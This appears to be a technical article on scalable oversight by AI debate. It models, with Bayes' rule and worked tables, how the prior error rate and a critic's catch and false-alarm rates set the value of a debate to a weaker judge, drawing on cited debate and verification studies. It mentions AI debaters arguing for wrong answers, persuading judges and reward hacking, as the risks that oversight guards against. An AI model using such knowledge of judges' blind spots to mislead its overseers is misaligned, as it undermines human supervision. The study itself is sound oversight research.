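# How prior error probability and message informativeness determine the value of debate to a judge

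## The judge's problem and the Bayesian model of it

Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which aims to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the argument and gives a verdict. Developers can use the verdict to decide whether to rely on the answer. They can also use it as a reward in training, so that a model learns to produce answers that survive criticism.

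### Why a weaker judge would want an argument

The difficulty is clearest in software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding systems quickly produce more code than people can review carefully. Many qualities of good work also have no automatic test. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give maintainable code as an example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains one model using another model's verdicts as reward.) They add that people cannot quickly judge a single attempt at a long task, because it can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. They expect developers to turn to AI judges, with current models grading the next generation. Such a judge is almost by definition weaker than the system it grades.

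An argument can help a judge because a specific objection is easier to check than a whole answer. Suppose an AI submits a program that tidies a calendar by merging overlapping bookings. The judge cannot tell from several hundred lines of code whether the program is correct. A critic, another AI, says that the program wrongly merges a meeting from nine to ten with one from ten to eleven. The AI that wrote the program replies that the specification requires back-to-back meetings to be merged. The judge now only has to check one input and one line of the specification before accepting or rejecting the program. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) similarly describe the aim of debate as breaking a complex question into simpler claims that a judge can decide directly.

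Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a zero-sum game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treated as an empirical matter. In support, they offered an analogy with complexity theory. A judge who can do only quick (polynomial-time) computations can check answers to problems in the class NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists believe is much larger.

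They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. An image classifier that saw six random pixels of a digit named it correctly 59.4% of the time. When two programs, one honest and one lying, picked the six pixels between them, the classifier, acting as judge, chose the honest program's label on 88.9% of images. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the classifier chose among ten labels when it worked alone and between two in the debate, while the liar could argue for the most convincing of nine wrong labels. But the classifier saw six pixels either way, so any part of the gain that came from the evidence came from which pixels it saw, not how many.

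### Two forms of debate, and consultancy as a baseline

In one common form of debate, the debaters defend opposing answers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges received a question about a story they could not read, with one correct and one incorrect answer. Two debaters who had read the story each defended one answer and could reveal short verified quotations. The judge stated a probability for each answer before the debate and after each round. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used the same form for little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of one model took three turns each, and the judges recorded which statement they believed, and how firmly, before and after reading the debate.

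The other common form of debate has a proposer and a critic, as in the calendar example, and the judge decides only whether the proposer's answer is correct. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic was free to agree or disagree with the proposer. On programming problems, it could help the judge as in the example, by giving an input on which the program breaks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded the critic with the share of the judge's votes that went against the proposer. Their shorter debate has a solution and a critique, and the longer one adds a rebuttal. The extra round therefore adds one message, whereas in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, an extra round added a speech from each debater.

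The two forms differ in how likely an answer is to be wrong before the debate begins. When experimenters randomly assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, each debater's answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. When a proposer supplies the answer, the chance that it is wrong is the proposer's error rate.

Experimenters measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues to the judge unopposed. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half of the time, and doubled its length limit so that each round held as much argument as a round of debate. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which people rate the output of a system whose honesty they cannot check. Elasky and colleagues preferred open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it gave. Making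 a consultant defend answers it would never have given artificially weakens the baseline, which makes debate look better than it is. In the calendar example, open consultancy means the judge sees the program and its author's defence of it, but no criticism.

### Bayes' rule

Before any debate, the judge has some idea of how likely the proposed program is to be wrong. This probability is the prior error probability, p. If both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad and p = 0.3, a judge without a debate should accept every program, and will be wrong 30% of the time. If p = 0.8, the judge should reject every program, and will be wrong 20% of the time. The starting error, v, is the judge's chance of a wrong verdict without debate. It equals the smaller of p and 1 − p, so it never exceeds one half.

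A message can improve on v only if its probability depends on the truth. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) give the usual reason to expect this dependence: the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments to choose from. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the dependence. It is the probability of the message if the answer is wrong, divided by its probability if the answer is right. If the critic objects to 80% of wrong programs (its catch rate, t) and to 20% of right ones (its false alarm rate, f), an objection has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the critic objected to every program, the ratio would be 1, and its objections would give the judge no information about whether a program was right, however well written they were.

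Bayes' rule turns this ratio into a new probability. The rule is simplest in odds, where the odds of a thing are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds that the program is wrong are 0.3/0.7, or 3/7. An objection multiplies them by 4, which gives 12/7, and odds of 12 to 7 are a probability of 12/19, about 63%. The judge, who would have accepted the program, now rejects it. If the critic raises no objection, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, the odds fall to 3/28, and the probability of error drops to about 10%. Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 1,000 programs:

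| | Critic objects | Critic does not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program wrong | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Program right | 140 | 560 | 700 |
| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

Of the 380 programs that draw an objection, 240 are wrong, which is 63%.

If the same critic reviews a better programmer, one who errs only one time in ten, the prior odds of error are 1/9. An objection raises them to 4/9, which is a 31% probability of error. The judge is much more worried than before the objection but still accepts the program. The objection is as strong as it was with the weaker programmer, but it no longer changes the verdict.

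Figures from practice seldom separate the critic's skill from the prior. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automatic reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding system, and that 46% of those comments lead the author to alter the code. If we roughly assume that an alteration marks a real fault, then 46% is a posterior probability, which depends on both the reviewer's skill and how faulty the code was to begin with. We can't calculate the likelihood ratio from it without knowing how many faults were in the changes that drew no comment.

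### Adding up several messages

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades, called the likelihood ratio a "factor" and explained how to combine several of them. In his example, a man may have died of heart failure. Turing supposes that one man in five does, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The man died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. On Turing's invented statistics, these three facts have factors of 8/3, 12/5 and 10 in favour of heart failure. Their product is 64, so the posterior odds are 16 to 1.

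Turing states that the factors can be multiplied only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, whether the theory is true or false. The probability of all three together is then the product of their separate probabilities in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so the ratio splits into three factors. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the evidence adds on a logarithmic scale. Turing's unit was the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. The three facts contribute 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans and the prior odds contribute −6, for a total of 12.1, which is again 16 to 1. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation, recommends log-odds less because they simplify calculation than because they make the strength of a piece of evidence easier to grasp. For example, an objection with a ratio of 4 moves the judge 6 decibans,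 whatever the judge believed before.

If a second critic tests the calendar program by a different method, with the same catch rate and false alarm rate, and also objects, the odds of an error become 3/7 × 4 × 4, or nearly 7 to 1, which is a probability of 87%. Two good critics will often agree because both have found the same bug, and this is consistent with the condition. The condition fails when something other than the truth makes critics agree. For example, two copies of one model may misread the specification in the same way, and a judge who scores their objections at 6 decibans each has then counted one mistake twice.

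The proposer's reply is not independent of the objection it answers. The calculation still works if the judge uses the probability of each message given both the truth and all earlier messages. Suppose that after an objection the proposer can point to a supporting line in the specification in 60% of the cases where the program is right and in 15% of those where it is wrong. A reply that cites such a line has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.60 = 1/4. It cancels the objection exactly, so the probability of error returns to 30% and the judge accepts. If the proposer can find no such line, the ratio is 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1, and the probability of error rises from 63% to 78%.

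### The Bayes-optimal judge

A Bayes-optimal judge knows how likely each message is if the answer is right and if it is wrong, uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the answer is wrong, and gives the verdict with the lowest expected loss. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the judge rejects the answer when the probability that it is wrong exceeds one half.

The two mistakes, accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one, may well not be equally bad. Elasky and colleagues argue that in training it is worse to accept a wrong answer, because this teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Trębacz and colleagues took the opposite view of a reviewer that programmers use every day. False alarms wear out programmers' trust, so they let the reviewer miss some errors in order to raise fewer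 false alarms. If accepting a faulty program is three times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the judge should reject when the probability of error exceeds one quarter, so at p = 0.3 the starting verdict is rejection. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the value of a message is the amount by which it lowers the probability of a wrong verdict.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model a judge of this kind. The judge starts with log-odds based on the prior and the initial material, then adds a log-likelihood ratio for each debater's message. Adding these ratios assumes that the messages are independent given the truth. A message that is equally likely under either answer adds zero, so it does not change the verdict.

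The definition assumes that someone knows the 80% and the 20%, which in practice means testing the critic on programs whose correctness is already known from another source. It also assumes an unbiased judge, and Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits prior beliefs. Before the debates run by Carro and colleagues, the human judges picked the true statement only 41.3% of the time. A Bayes-optimal judge could not be in that position, since a judge who knew of a 58.7% error rate would reverse every verdict, but people with mistaken beliefs do not know which of their verdicts to reverse. The figure partly reflects the experiment's design, because the experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to start from a mistaken general belief.

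The definition also assumes unlimited reasoning. Taken literally, this would let the judge work out alone whether the calendar program is correct, which would make the debate pointless. This is not a problem for the study by Michael and colleagues, whose judges lacked the story itself and could not have recovered it by reasoning. But the judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues saw the whole problem and the whole answer, and lacked only the ability to check one against the other. For such cases the model needs the slightly artificial assumption that the judge weighs messages perfectly but still cannot work out alone whether the program is correct.

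The Bayesian model is still useful because it sets an upper limit on a judge's accuracy. The Bayes-optimal judge picks the likelier verdict on each transcript, which minimizes the chance of error on that transcript and therefore the average over all transcripts. No other judge with the same background knowledge can be more accurate on the same transcripts. A real judge may gain from a round that is worthless to the Bayes-optimal one, for instance when it restates a point the judge missed the first time, but this only corrects the judge's own earlier mistake. The limit holds for a given pair of debaters, and debaters who want to win may write differently for a different judge.

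Reading a debate also takes the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts human time among the most expensive resources in oversight, and measures a debate by how few bits of the transcript the judge must inspect. Michael and colleagues penalized judges for prolonging a debate. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each decision to continue, so they did best to stop when the next round was likely to help too little to justify the penalty. The best time to stop depends on how uncertain the judge is at the start and on how much the debaters' messages differ between when the answer is right and when it is wrong. How do these two quantities determine a debate's value to the judge, and when does more debate stop helping?

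## The value of a single message

In the smallest possible debate, the judge reads one message and then gives a verdict. We assume for now that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, so the judge wants to be correct as often as possible.

### The general formula

Without the message, the judge gives the likelier verdict and is correct with probability max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two prior probabilities. The message changes p to a posterior probability, q. The judge again gives the likelier verdict, and is now correct with probability max(q, 1 − q). Before the debate nobody knows which message will arrive, so we have to average over the possible messages, weighting each by its probability. If E stands for this average, then

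value = E[max(q, 1 − q)] − max(p, 1 − p)

A message's value is the expected probability of the more likely answer after the message, minus the probability of the more likely answer before it. This equals the expected reduction in error, v − E[min(q, 1 − q)], where v is the probability of error before the message and q is the posterior probability of one of the two answers.

The critic of the calendar program objected to 80% of wrong programs and 20% of right ones. With the weaker programmer (p = 0.3), the critic objects 38% of the time, and the judge is then correct with probability 0.63. The critic stays silent the other 62% of the time, and the judge is then correct with probability 0.90. The average is 0.80, against 0.70 without the critic, so the message has a value of 0.10. With the better programmer (p = 0.1), the judge accepts the program after either message, and is correct with probability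 0.69 after an objection and 0.97 after silence. The average is exactly 0.90, the same as without the critic, so the message has a value of zero.

### Why the value is never negative and often zero

The judge's posteriors always average to the prior, so a judge who accepts every answer errs with probability p, with or without a critic. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to identify an easy mistake in designing AI agents, which is to rate each possible check by how much it lowers the expected loss of an action the agent has already chosen. Information has value only when it can change what the agent does, so that reduction is always zero on average, and the agent would never make a check that carried any penalty.

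Plotted against p, the judge's error min(p, 1 − p) is shaped like a tent, rising from zero to a peak of one half at p = 1/2 and falling back to zero. A message with two possible forms moves the judge from p to one of two points on this graph, one on each side of p. The expected error after the message is the height, at p, of the straight line joining those points. Because the graph is concave, the line never passes above it, and the gap between them at p is the value of the message. If both points are on the same slope, the line lies along the graph and there is no gap. The message therefore has value only if one of its forms can move the judge past the peak, to the other verdict. By Jensen's inequality, a message with any number of possible forms never raises the expected error, because the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average.

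A second proof needs no geometry. A judge who has read the message can still give the verdict they would have given without it, so reading it can't make them worse off in expectation, and it makes them better off if it might change the best verdict. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, credits the theorem to a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, and finds earlier versions in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics and in two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents*, trace the economic side of the idea to Ronald Howard's 1966 *Information Value Theory*, which put a value on evidence.

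Skyrms spells out the theorem's conditions. The information must be free, and getting it must not alter what it is about. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure that it is dry. A critique does not change the program it criticizes, so a single debate meets the second condition. The decision maker must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, though real judges may do neither.

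### A message that is equally reliable either way

Suppose the message declares the answer right or wrong and is mistaken with probability ε, whichever is true, where ε is below one half. Suppose also that p is at most one half, so that v = p. The four possible cases have these probabilities:

| | Answer wrong | Answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Message declares it wrong | p(1 − ε) | (1 − p)ε |
| Message declares it right | pε | (1 − p)(1 − ε) |

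In each row the judge gives the verdict that fits the larger entry, and errs with the probability in the smaller one. In the bottom row the smaller entry is pε, since p is no larger than 1 − p and ε is smaller than 1 − ε. In the top row it could be either. Adding the two rows gives

error = pε + min(p(1 − ε), (1 − p)ε)

= min(pε + p − pε, pε + ε − pε)

= min(p, ε)

If p is above one half, the same steps work with 1 − p in place of p. In general, then, the error after the message is min(v, ε), and

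value = v − min(v, ε) = max(0, v − ε)

The judge should either ignore the message or adopt its conclusion. The calendar critic is wrong with probability ε = 0.2, so it reduced the judge's error from 0.3 to 0.2 with the weaker programmer. It did not help with the better programmer, because the judge was already right 90% of the time and the critic is right only 80% of the time.

When ε is above one half, the judge can take the message to mean its opposite, and 1 − ε takes the place of ε. Similarly, Aksu (2026) notes in *Odds Law* that a verifier that passes wrong answers more often than right ones becomes useful once its verdicts are swapped. Papamarkou and colleagues found such a verifier when they asked a small language model to judge programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of coding problems. It passed wrong programs about ten percentage points more often than right ones.

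### The critic's window

Most critics make the two kinds of mistake at different rates, so they need both a catch rate t and a false alarm rate f. Suppose t is larger than f, and start with p at or below one half, where the judge would accept the answer without a critique. If the critic raises no objection, the answer is even more likely to be right, and the judge still accepts. Only an objection can change the verdict. The critic objects to a wrong answer with probability pt and to a right one with probability (1 − p)f. By rejecting after an objection, the judge avoids pt of the errors and adds (1 − p)f new ones. This is worth doing only if the difference is positive, so

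value = max(0, pt − (1 − p)f) when p ≤ 1/2

Above one half, the judge starts from rejection, an objection only confirms the verdict, and silence is the message that can change it. By accepting after silence, the judge saves the right answers to which the critic did not object, (1 − p)(1 − f), and lets in the wrong answers that the critic missed, p(1 − t):

value = max(0, (1 − p)(1 − f) − p(1 − t)) when p ≥ 1/2

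At p = 1/2 both formulas give (t − f)/2. This is the highest value the critic can have, because the first formula never decreases as p rises and the second never increases. Setting each difference to zero gives the edges of a window outside which the critic is worthless:

f/(t + f) < p < (1 − f)/(2 − t − f)

Below the window, an answer is still probably right even after an objection. Above it, an answer is still probably wrong even after silence.

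A more careful critic than the one in the calendar example, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05, has a window from about 0.059 to 0.826.

| p | Probability of error after an objection | Probability of error after silence | Wrong verdicts without critic | Wrong verdicts with critic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.457 | 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.640 | 0.023 | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.035 |
| 0.30 | 0.873 | 0.083 | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.205 |
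| 0.50 | 0.941 | 0.174 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.70 | 0.974 | 0.329 | 0.30 | 0.155 | 0.145 |
| 0.85 | 0.989 | 0.544 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |

At p = 0.05, an objection raises the probability of error from 5% to 46%, which is not enough to change the verdict. A judge who always followed the critic would give a wrong verdict 5.75% of the time, compared with 5% for a judge who never read the critique.

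The critic is worthless at p = 0.05 partly because the judge can only accept or reject. Suppose the judge could instead request a new attempt whenever the critic objected to a program. Aksu analyses this arrangement, in which a system generates answers until one passes a check. Any informative verifier then helps, because an answer that passes is more likely to be right than an unchecked one. With the critic in the table, only 1.1% of the programs that pass would be wrong, and about one extra attempt would be needed for every ten programs. This assumes that the critic's mistakes are independent across attempts, which seems doubtful if the programmer keeps repeating a bug that the critic can't detect.

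### What t − f measures, and what it leaves out

Papamarkou and colleagues measure a critic's informativeness by the difference between its pass rates on right and wrong programs. These rates are 1 − f and 1 − t, so the difference is t − f, which is twice the critic's value at p = 1/2. They estimated it for programs written by six language models on nine coding benchmarks. A syntax checker scored at most about 0.1 on two collections of short Python functions, because nearly all the programs, right or wrong, were valid Python. Running a problem's public tests was the most informative check on average.

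Away from p = 1/2, the difference can mislead. The study also used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a critic, which read the problem and the code change and answered pass or fail. For bug fixes that the model Qwen3-Coder wrote on a benchmark called HumanEvalFix, this critic scored 0.79. For the same model's patches on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, it scored only 0.42. But 96% of the bug fixes were right, which makes p about 0.04, while on SWE-Bench Verified p was about 0.48. The formula for p ≤ 1/2 can be rewritten to bring out the difference this makes:

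pt − (1 − p)f = p(t − f) − (1 − 2p)f

The last term is a penalty for false alarms, and it grows as p falls. On HumanEvalFix, the critic's value to an accept-or-reject judge cannot exceed 0.03, and it is zero if the critic objects to more than about 3% of right fixes. On SWE-Bench Verified, the value is between 0.17 and 0.20 whatever the false alarm rate. The critic with the lower score is therefore worth at least five times as much. (The 0.79 is itself a rough estimate, since Qwen3-Coder produced only about twenty wrong fixes.)

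A real critique can be worded in countless ways, so it has no single catch rate, and the total variation distance (TV) replaces t − f. TV is the largest gap, over all possible sets of messages, between a set's probability when the answer is wrong and its probability when the answer is right. Huang (2026), in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy*, restates the classical result that the lowest possible error at p = 1/2 is (1 − TV)/2. For the critic in the table, that gives (1 − 0.75)/2 = 0.125, as before. Huang adds that TV is no longer enough when one of the two mistakes is worse than the other.

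### Unequal costs

Let accepting a wrong answer cost k times as much as rejecting a right one, and measure losses in wrongly rejected answers. Accepting has an expected loss of kp and rejecting has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the judge should reject when p exceeds 1/(1 + k). The value of the critic becomes

max(0, kpt − (1 − p)f) when p ≤ 1/(1 + k)

max(0, (1 − p)(1 − f) − kp(1 − t)) when p ≥ 1/(1 + k)

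The costs have the same effect as multiplying the prior odds of error by k. The peak moves to the new threshold, and the window moves with it. For the critic with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05:

| Cost of accepting a wrong answer, relative to rejecting a right one | Judge rejects above | Window |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.75 | 0.158 to 0.934 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.059 to 0.826 |
| Three times | 0.25 | 0.020 to 0.613 |

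If wrong acceptances are three times as bad as wrong rejections, the critic becomes useful at p = 0.05, where it cuts the expected loss from 0.15 to about 0.08. It becomes worthless at p = 0.7, where it previously halved the error, because the judge now rejects even answers the critic doesn't object to. If false alarms matter more, as they did for Trębacz and colleagues, the range of p in which the critic is useful shifts upward, and at p = 0.10 its objections are no longer strong enough for the judge to act on.

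If p is fixed, the critic is useful only when the stakes are neither too low nor too high. At p = 0.10, it is useful when k is between about 0.56 and 43. Below that range the judge accepts everything. Above it the judge rejects everything, because even a program without an objection has a 2.3% chance of being wrong, which is too high a risk at those stakes. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent that relies on a stored memory, such as a shipping address saved sixty days ago. The agent should send routine documents without checking, but confirm the address before sending something valuable. If the possible loss is large enough and the check is imperfect, the agent should decline without checking, since even a confirmation would not make it safe to go ahead. In a simulated environment, their system chose checks by their expected effect on the decision. It spent 33.9% less on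 verification than a fixed policy with the same inputs and went ahead with more actions.

The costs can come from testing as well as from mistaken verdicts. Papamarkou and colleagues had their controller decide whether to run a program through a final test. A correct program earned 100 units. When the test cost 90 units, it was worth running only on programs with at least a 90% chance of being correct, but when it cost 5, a 5% chance was enough. Once the test cost less than about a tenth of the reward, the best policy was usually to skip the critics and test everything.

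### Judges who report a probability

A judge may also have to state a probability instead of a verdict, as in the study by Michael and colleagues. Under logarithmic loss, the judge loses −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer, and does best by reporting their true belief. The expected loss at belief p is then the entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The message lowers the expected loss from H(p) to E[H(q)], and the difference is the mutual information between the message and the truth. Plotted against the judge's probability, verdict error is two straight lines that meet at a peak, while entropy is a smooth curve that bends downward everywhere. A line between any two points on the entropy curve therefore lies strictly below it, so every message with a likelihood ratio other than 1 has some value unless the judge is already certain.

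At p = 0.05, the critic with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05 provides 0.12 bits, although it never changes a verdict. The same critic can also provide more information at a value of p where it improves verdicts less. It provides 0.24 bits at p = 0.85, where its value for verdicts is zero, and 0.21 bits at p = 0.10, where it removes a third of the wrong verdicts.

They can also disagree about two critics at the same prior. At p = 0.05, a thorough critic with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05 and a cautious critic that objects to half of all wrong programs and never to a right one both provide 0.12 bits. But the cautious critic's objections are conclusive, so the judge can act on them, and the rate of wrong verdicts falls from 5% to 2.5%. Yueksel (2026) concludes more generally in *Verification with Transfer* that no single number, including mutual information, can rank sources of information for every task.

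Which measure to use depends on how the judge's opinion will be used. Lindley, who proposed in the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* to measure experiments by Shannon's information, had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. A developer who uses the verdict to accept or reject a program should count wrong verdicts. Mutual information is the better measure if the judge's probability will be used as a graded reward, and it also reflects shifts in belief that could matter if more messages follow.

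### When one critic is better at every prior

Sometimes the choice of measure makes no difference. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if it is at least as good for every decision problem. That is, whatever actions are available and whatever losses they lead to, a decision maker can use the more informative experiment to achieve any expected losses achievable with the other. Blackwell took this definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

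Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, gives short proofs that one source is more informative than another in this sense exactly when adding noise to the first can reproduce the second, provided that the noise does not depend on the truth. Suppose a careless assistant passes on the thorough critic's objections but loses a quarter of them at random. The judge then sees a catch rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.0375. Despite the lower false alarm rate, the assistant's version is no better at any prior or any costs, because the judge could have thrown away a quarter of the objections at random.

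Blackwell's test is easy to apply when a message has only two forms, such as objection and silence. It uses the probability that the answer is right after each form, starting from even odds. One critic is at least as informative as another if its lower probability is at least as low and its higher probability is at least as high. For the thorough critic, these probabilities are 0.05/0.85 = 0.059 after an objection and 0.95/1.15 = 0.826 after silence, which are also the edges of its window. One critic is therefore at least as good as another at every prior exactly when its window contains the other's. The original calendar critic's window runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so the thorough critic is at least as good at every prior.

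The test is this simple because the answer is either right or wrong. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) reports that with two possible states, the different ways of comparing experiments all agree, and that false alarms and misses are enough to describe the experiments. A critic that is at least as good as another for accept-or-reject verdicts at every prior is therefore also at least as good under logarithmic loss. Such rankings are fragile with three states, for example if the judge must tell harmless bugs from dangerous ones. Blackwell's 1951 paper includes a yes-or-no experiment on three states whose advantage over any less informative yes-or-no experiment can disappear after an arbitrarily small change in the less informative one's probabilities.

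Many pairs of critics have no fixed ranking, even with two states. The cautious critic's window runs from 0 to 0.667, which neither contains the thorough critic's window nor lies inside it. When wrong programs are rare, the cautious critic is more valuable because it never raises a false alarm. The two are equally valuable at p = 1/7, and above that the thorough critic is more valuable because it catches more errors. At p = 0.5, the thorough critic is worth 0.375 and the cautious critic 0.25. The crossing point also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If accepting a wrong program is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the cautious critic is better only when fewer than one program in nineteen is wrong. Even a developer who has measured both critics perfectly needs an estimate of p to choose between them.

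## Where the prior error probability comes from

To use these formulas, a developer needs a value for p, the prior error probability, but people use "prior" for three different things. The base rate is the share of wrong answers on a set of tasks, such as the 30% of calendar programs that the weaker programmer gets wrong. The judge's estimate is the probability the judge assigns to one particular program being wrong, after looking it over but before any debate. The judge's opinion about the subject is a belief that predates the answer, such as the belief that a calendar should never merge back-to-back meetings.

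The value of a message depends on the judge's estimate of the error probability, provided that the estimate is accurate. The judge can use the base rate as that estimate only when they learn nothing from looking at the answer. An opinion about the subject may be a good guide to which answers are wrong, a bad one, or no guide.

### How inspection sorts the answers

Suppose the judge skims 1,000 programs by the weaker programmer and sorts them by how they look. The critic is the thorough one, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05.

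| How the program looks | Programs | Wrong programs | p | Wrong verdicts without critic | Wrong verdicts with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 600 | 24 | 0.04 | 24 | 24 |
| Unclear | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 | 25 |
| Broken | 200 | 176 | 0.88 | 24 | 24 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 148 | 73 |

The skim alone cuts the number of wrong verdicts from 300 to 148. The critic removes another 75, all of them among the unclear programs. The clean and the broken programs lie outside the critic's window, so the judge could skip four critiques in five and be right just as often. Without the skim, the same critic would have removed 205, so this judge could have seen much of what the critic reports without its help.

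The table assumes that the critic is equally good in all three groups. This is optimistic for the clean programs, since the critic may well miss a bug that the judge missed.

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could. A Bayes-optimal judge could benefit even from a less accurate critic. This judge errs on 14.8% of programs after the skim, yet a critic that errs on 20% of right programs and 20% of wrong ones would still reduce the wrong verdicts on unclear programs from 100 to 40. But the judge has to know which of its own verdicts are unreliable, and real judges may not. In the two of five model pairings where debate did not help, the AI judges also checked answers far less often after a critic had spoken, and treated its disagreement as testimony.

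### Assigning the two sides at random

Many experiments fix p at one half by randomly assigning the right and wrong answers to both debaters and consultants, mainly to make the accuracies of the two protocols comparable. If a judge knows that a model is right 90% of the time, the judge can match that accuracy by accepting every answer, without supervising the model at all. A debate judge who sees two assigned answers can't use this shortcut, so comparing the two accuracies would be unfair to debate. Assigning right and wrong answers equally often rules out the shortcut in both protocols.

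Setting p at 0.5 also makes effects easier to detect. The thorough critic is worth 37.5 percentage points at p = 0.5 but only 3.5 at p = 0.10, and an experimenter would need nearly fifty times as many judgments to detect the smaller difference equally reliably. A p near one half can also occur in practice, because a developer who sends only the doubtful answers to debate, as in the table above, brings p back towards that value.

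The drawback is that the wrong answers come from an answer key rather than from the model. A developer wants to catch the mistakes a model actually makes, and those may be harder to expose.

### Letting the model choose its answer

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared assigned protocols with open ones. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer that the model gives when asked directly. Open debate adds an opponent who defends the alternative. The model, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the right answer to 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of questions without a hidden text and 71% of questions with images. The base rates of error were therefore 0.12, 0.16 and 0.29.

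Judges noticed the model's wrong choices much more often in open debate than in open consultancy, but they judged its right choices somewhat less accurately. At a base rate of 0.12, right choices outnumber wrong ones by more than seven to one, so the second effect matters a lot. A judge who rejects 40% of wrong choices after a debate must reject fewer than 5.5% of right ones to do better than accepting everything. On the questions with a hidden text, open consultancy produced more accurate verdicts than open debate. On the other questions, the two were about equally accurate for the strongest judge, and weaker judges did worse with debate.

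In these results, judges did worse against consultants defending a wrong answer the model had chosen itself than against consultants assigned a wrong answer, probably because the model errs on the harder questions. A catch rate from an experiment that assigns right and wrong answers equally often is therefore probably higher than the rate in deployment would be. The results do not show what a judge would do if they knew the base rate, because Kenton and colleagues obtained them by re-sorting transcripts from their assigned experiments, and the judges never learned which answer the model preferred.

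Khan, another debate researcher, objects to open consultancy because non-experts struggle to tell truth from lies when they hear only one side. Khan can produce a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who hears either one alone might accept it. Such an argument has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Open consultancy can then score well only because the consultant is usually right.

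In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told their 192 judges that a language model was right most of the time, but not always. Each judge answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, and could question the model before giving a final answer. The model's answer was right on exactly three of the four.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. A judge using Bayes' rule would also have scored 75%, because odds of 3 to 1 in the model's favour outweigh an opinion that is right 55% of the time. Half of the participants had first read arguments the model wrote for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant benefit overall. In an exploratory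 analysis, however, those who had read both arguments did better on the questions the model got wrong.

### Rare and costly errors

In deployment, errors may be rare but serious, which makes the critic useful at lower prior error probabilities. If accepting a faulty program is three times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the judge should act on the thorough critic's objections even for the 600 clean-looking programs. The critic would catch 19 of the 24 faulty programs in that group and object to 29 sound ones.

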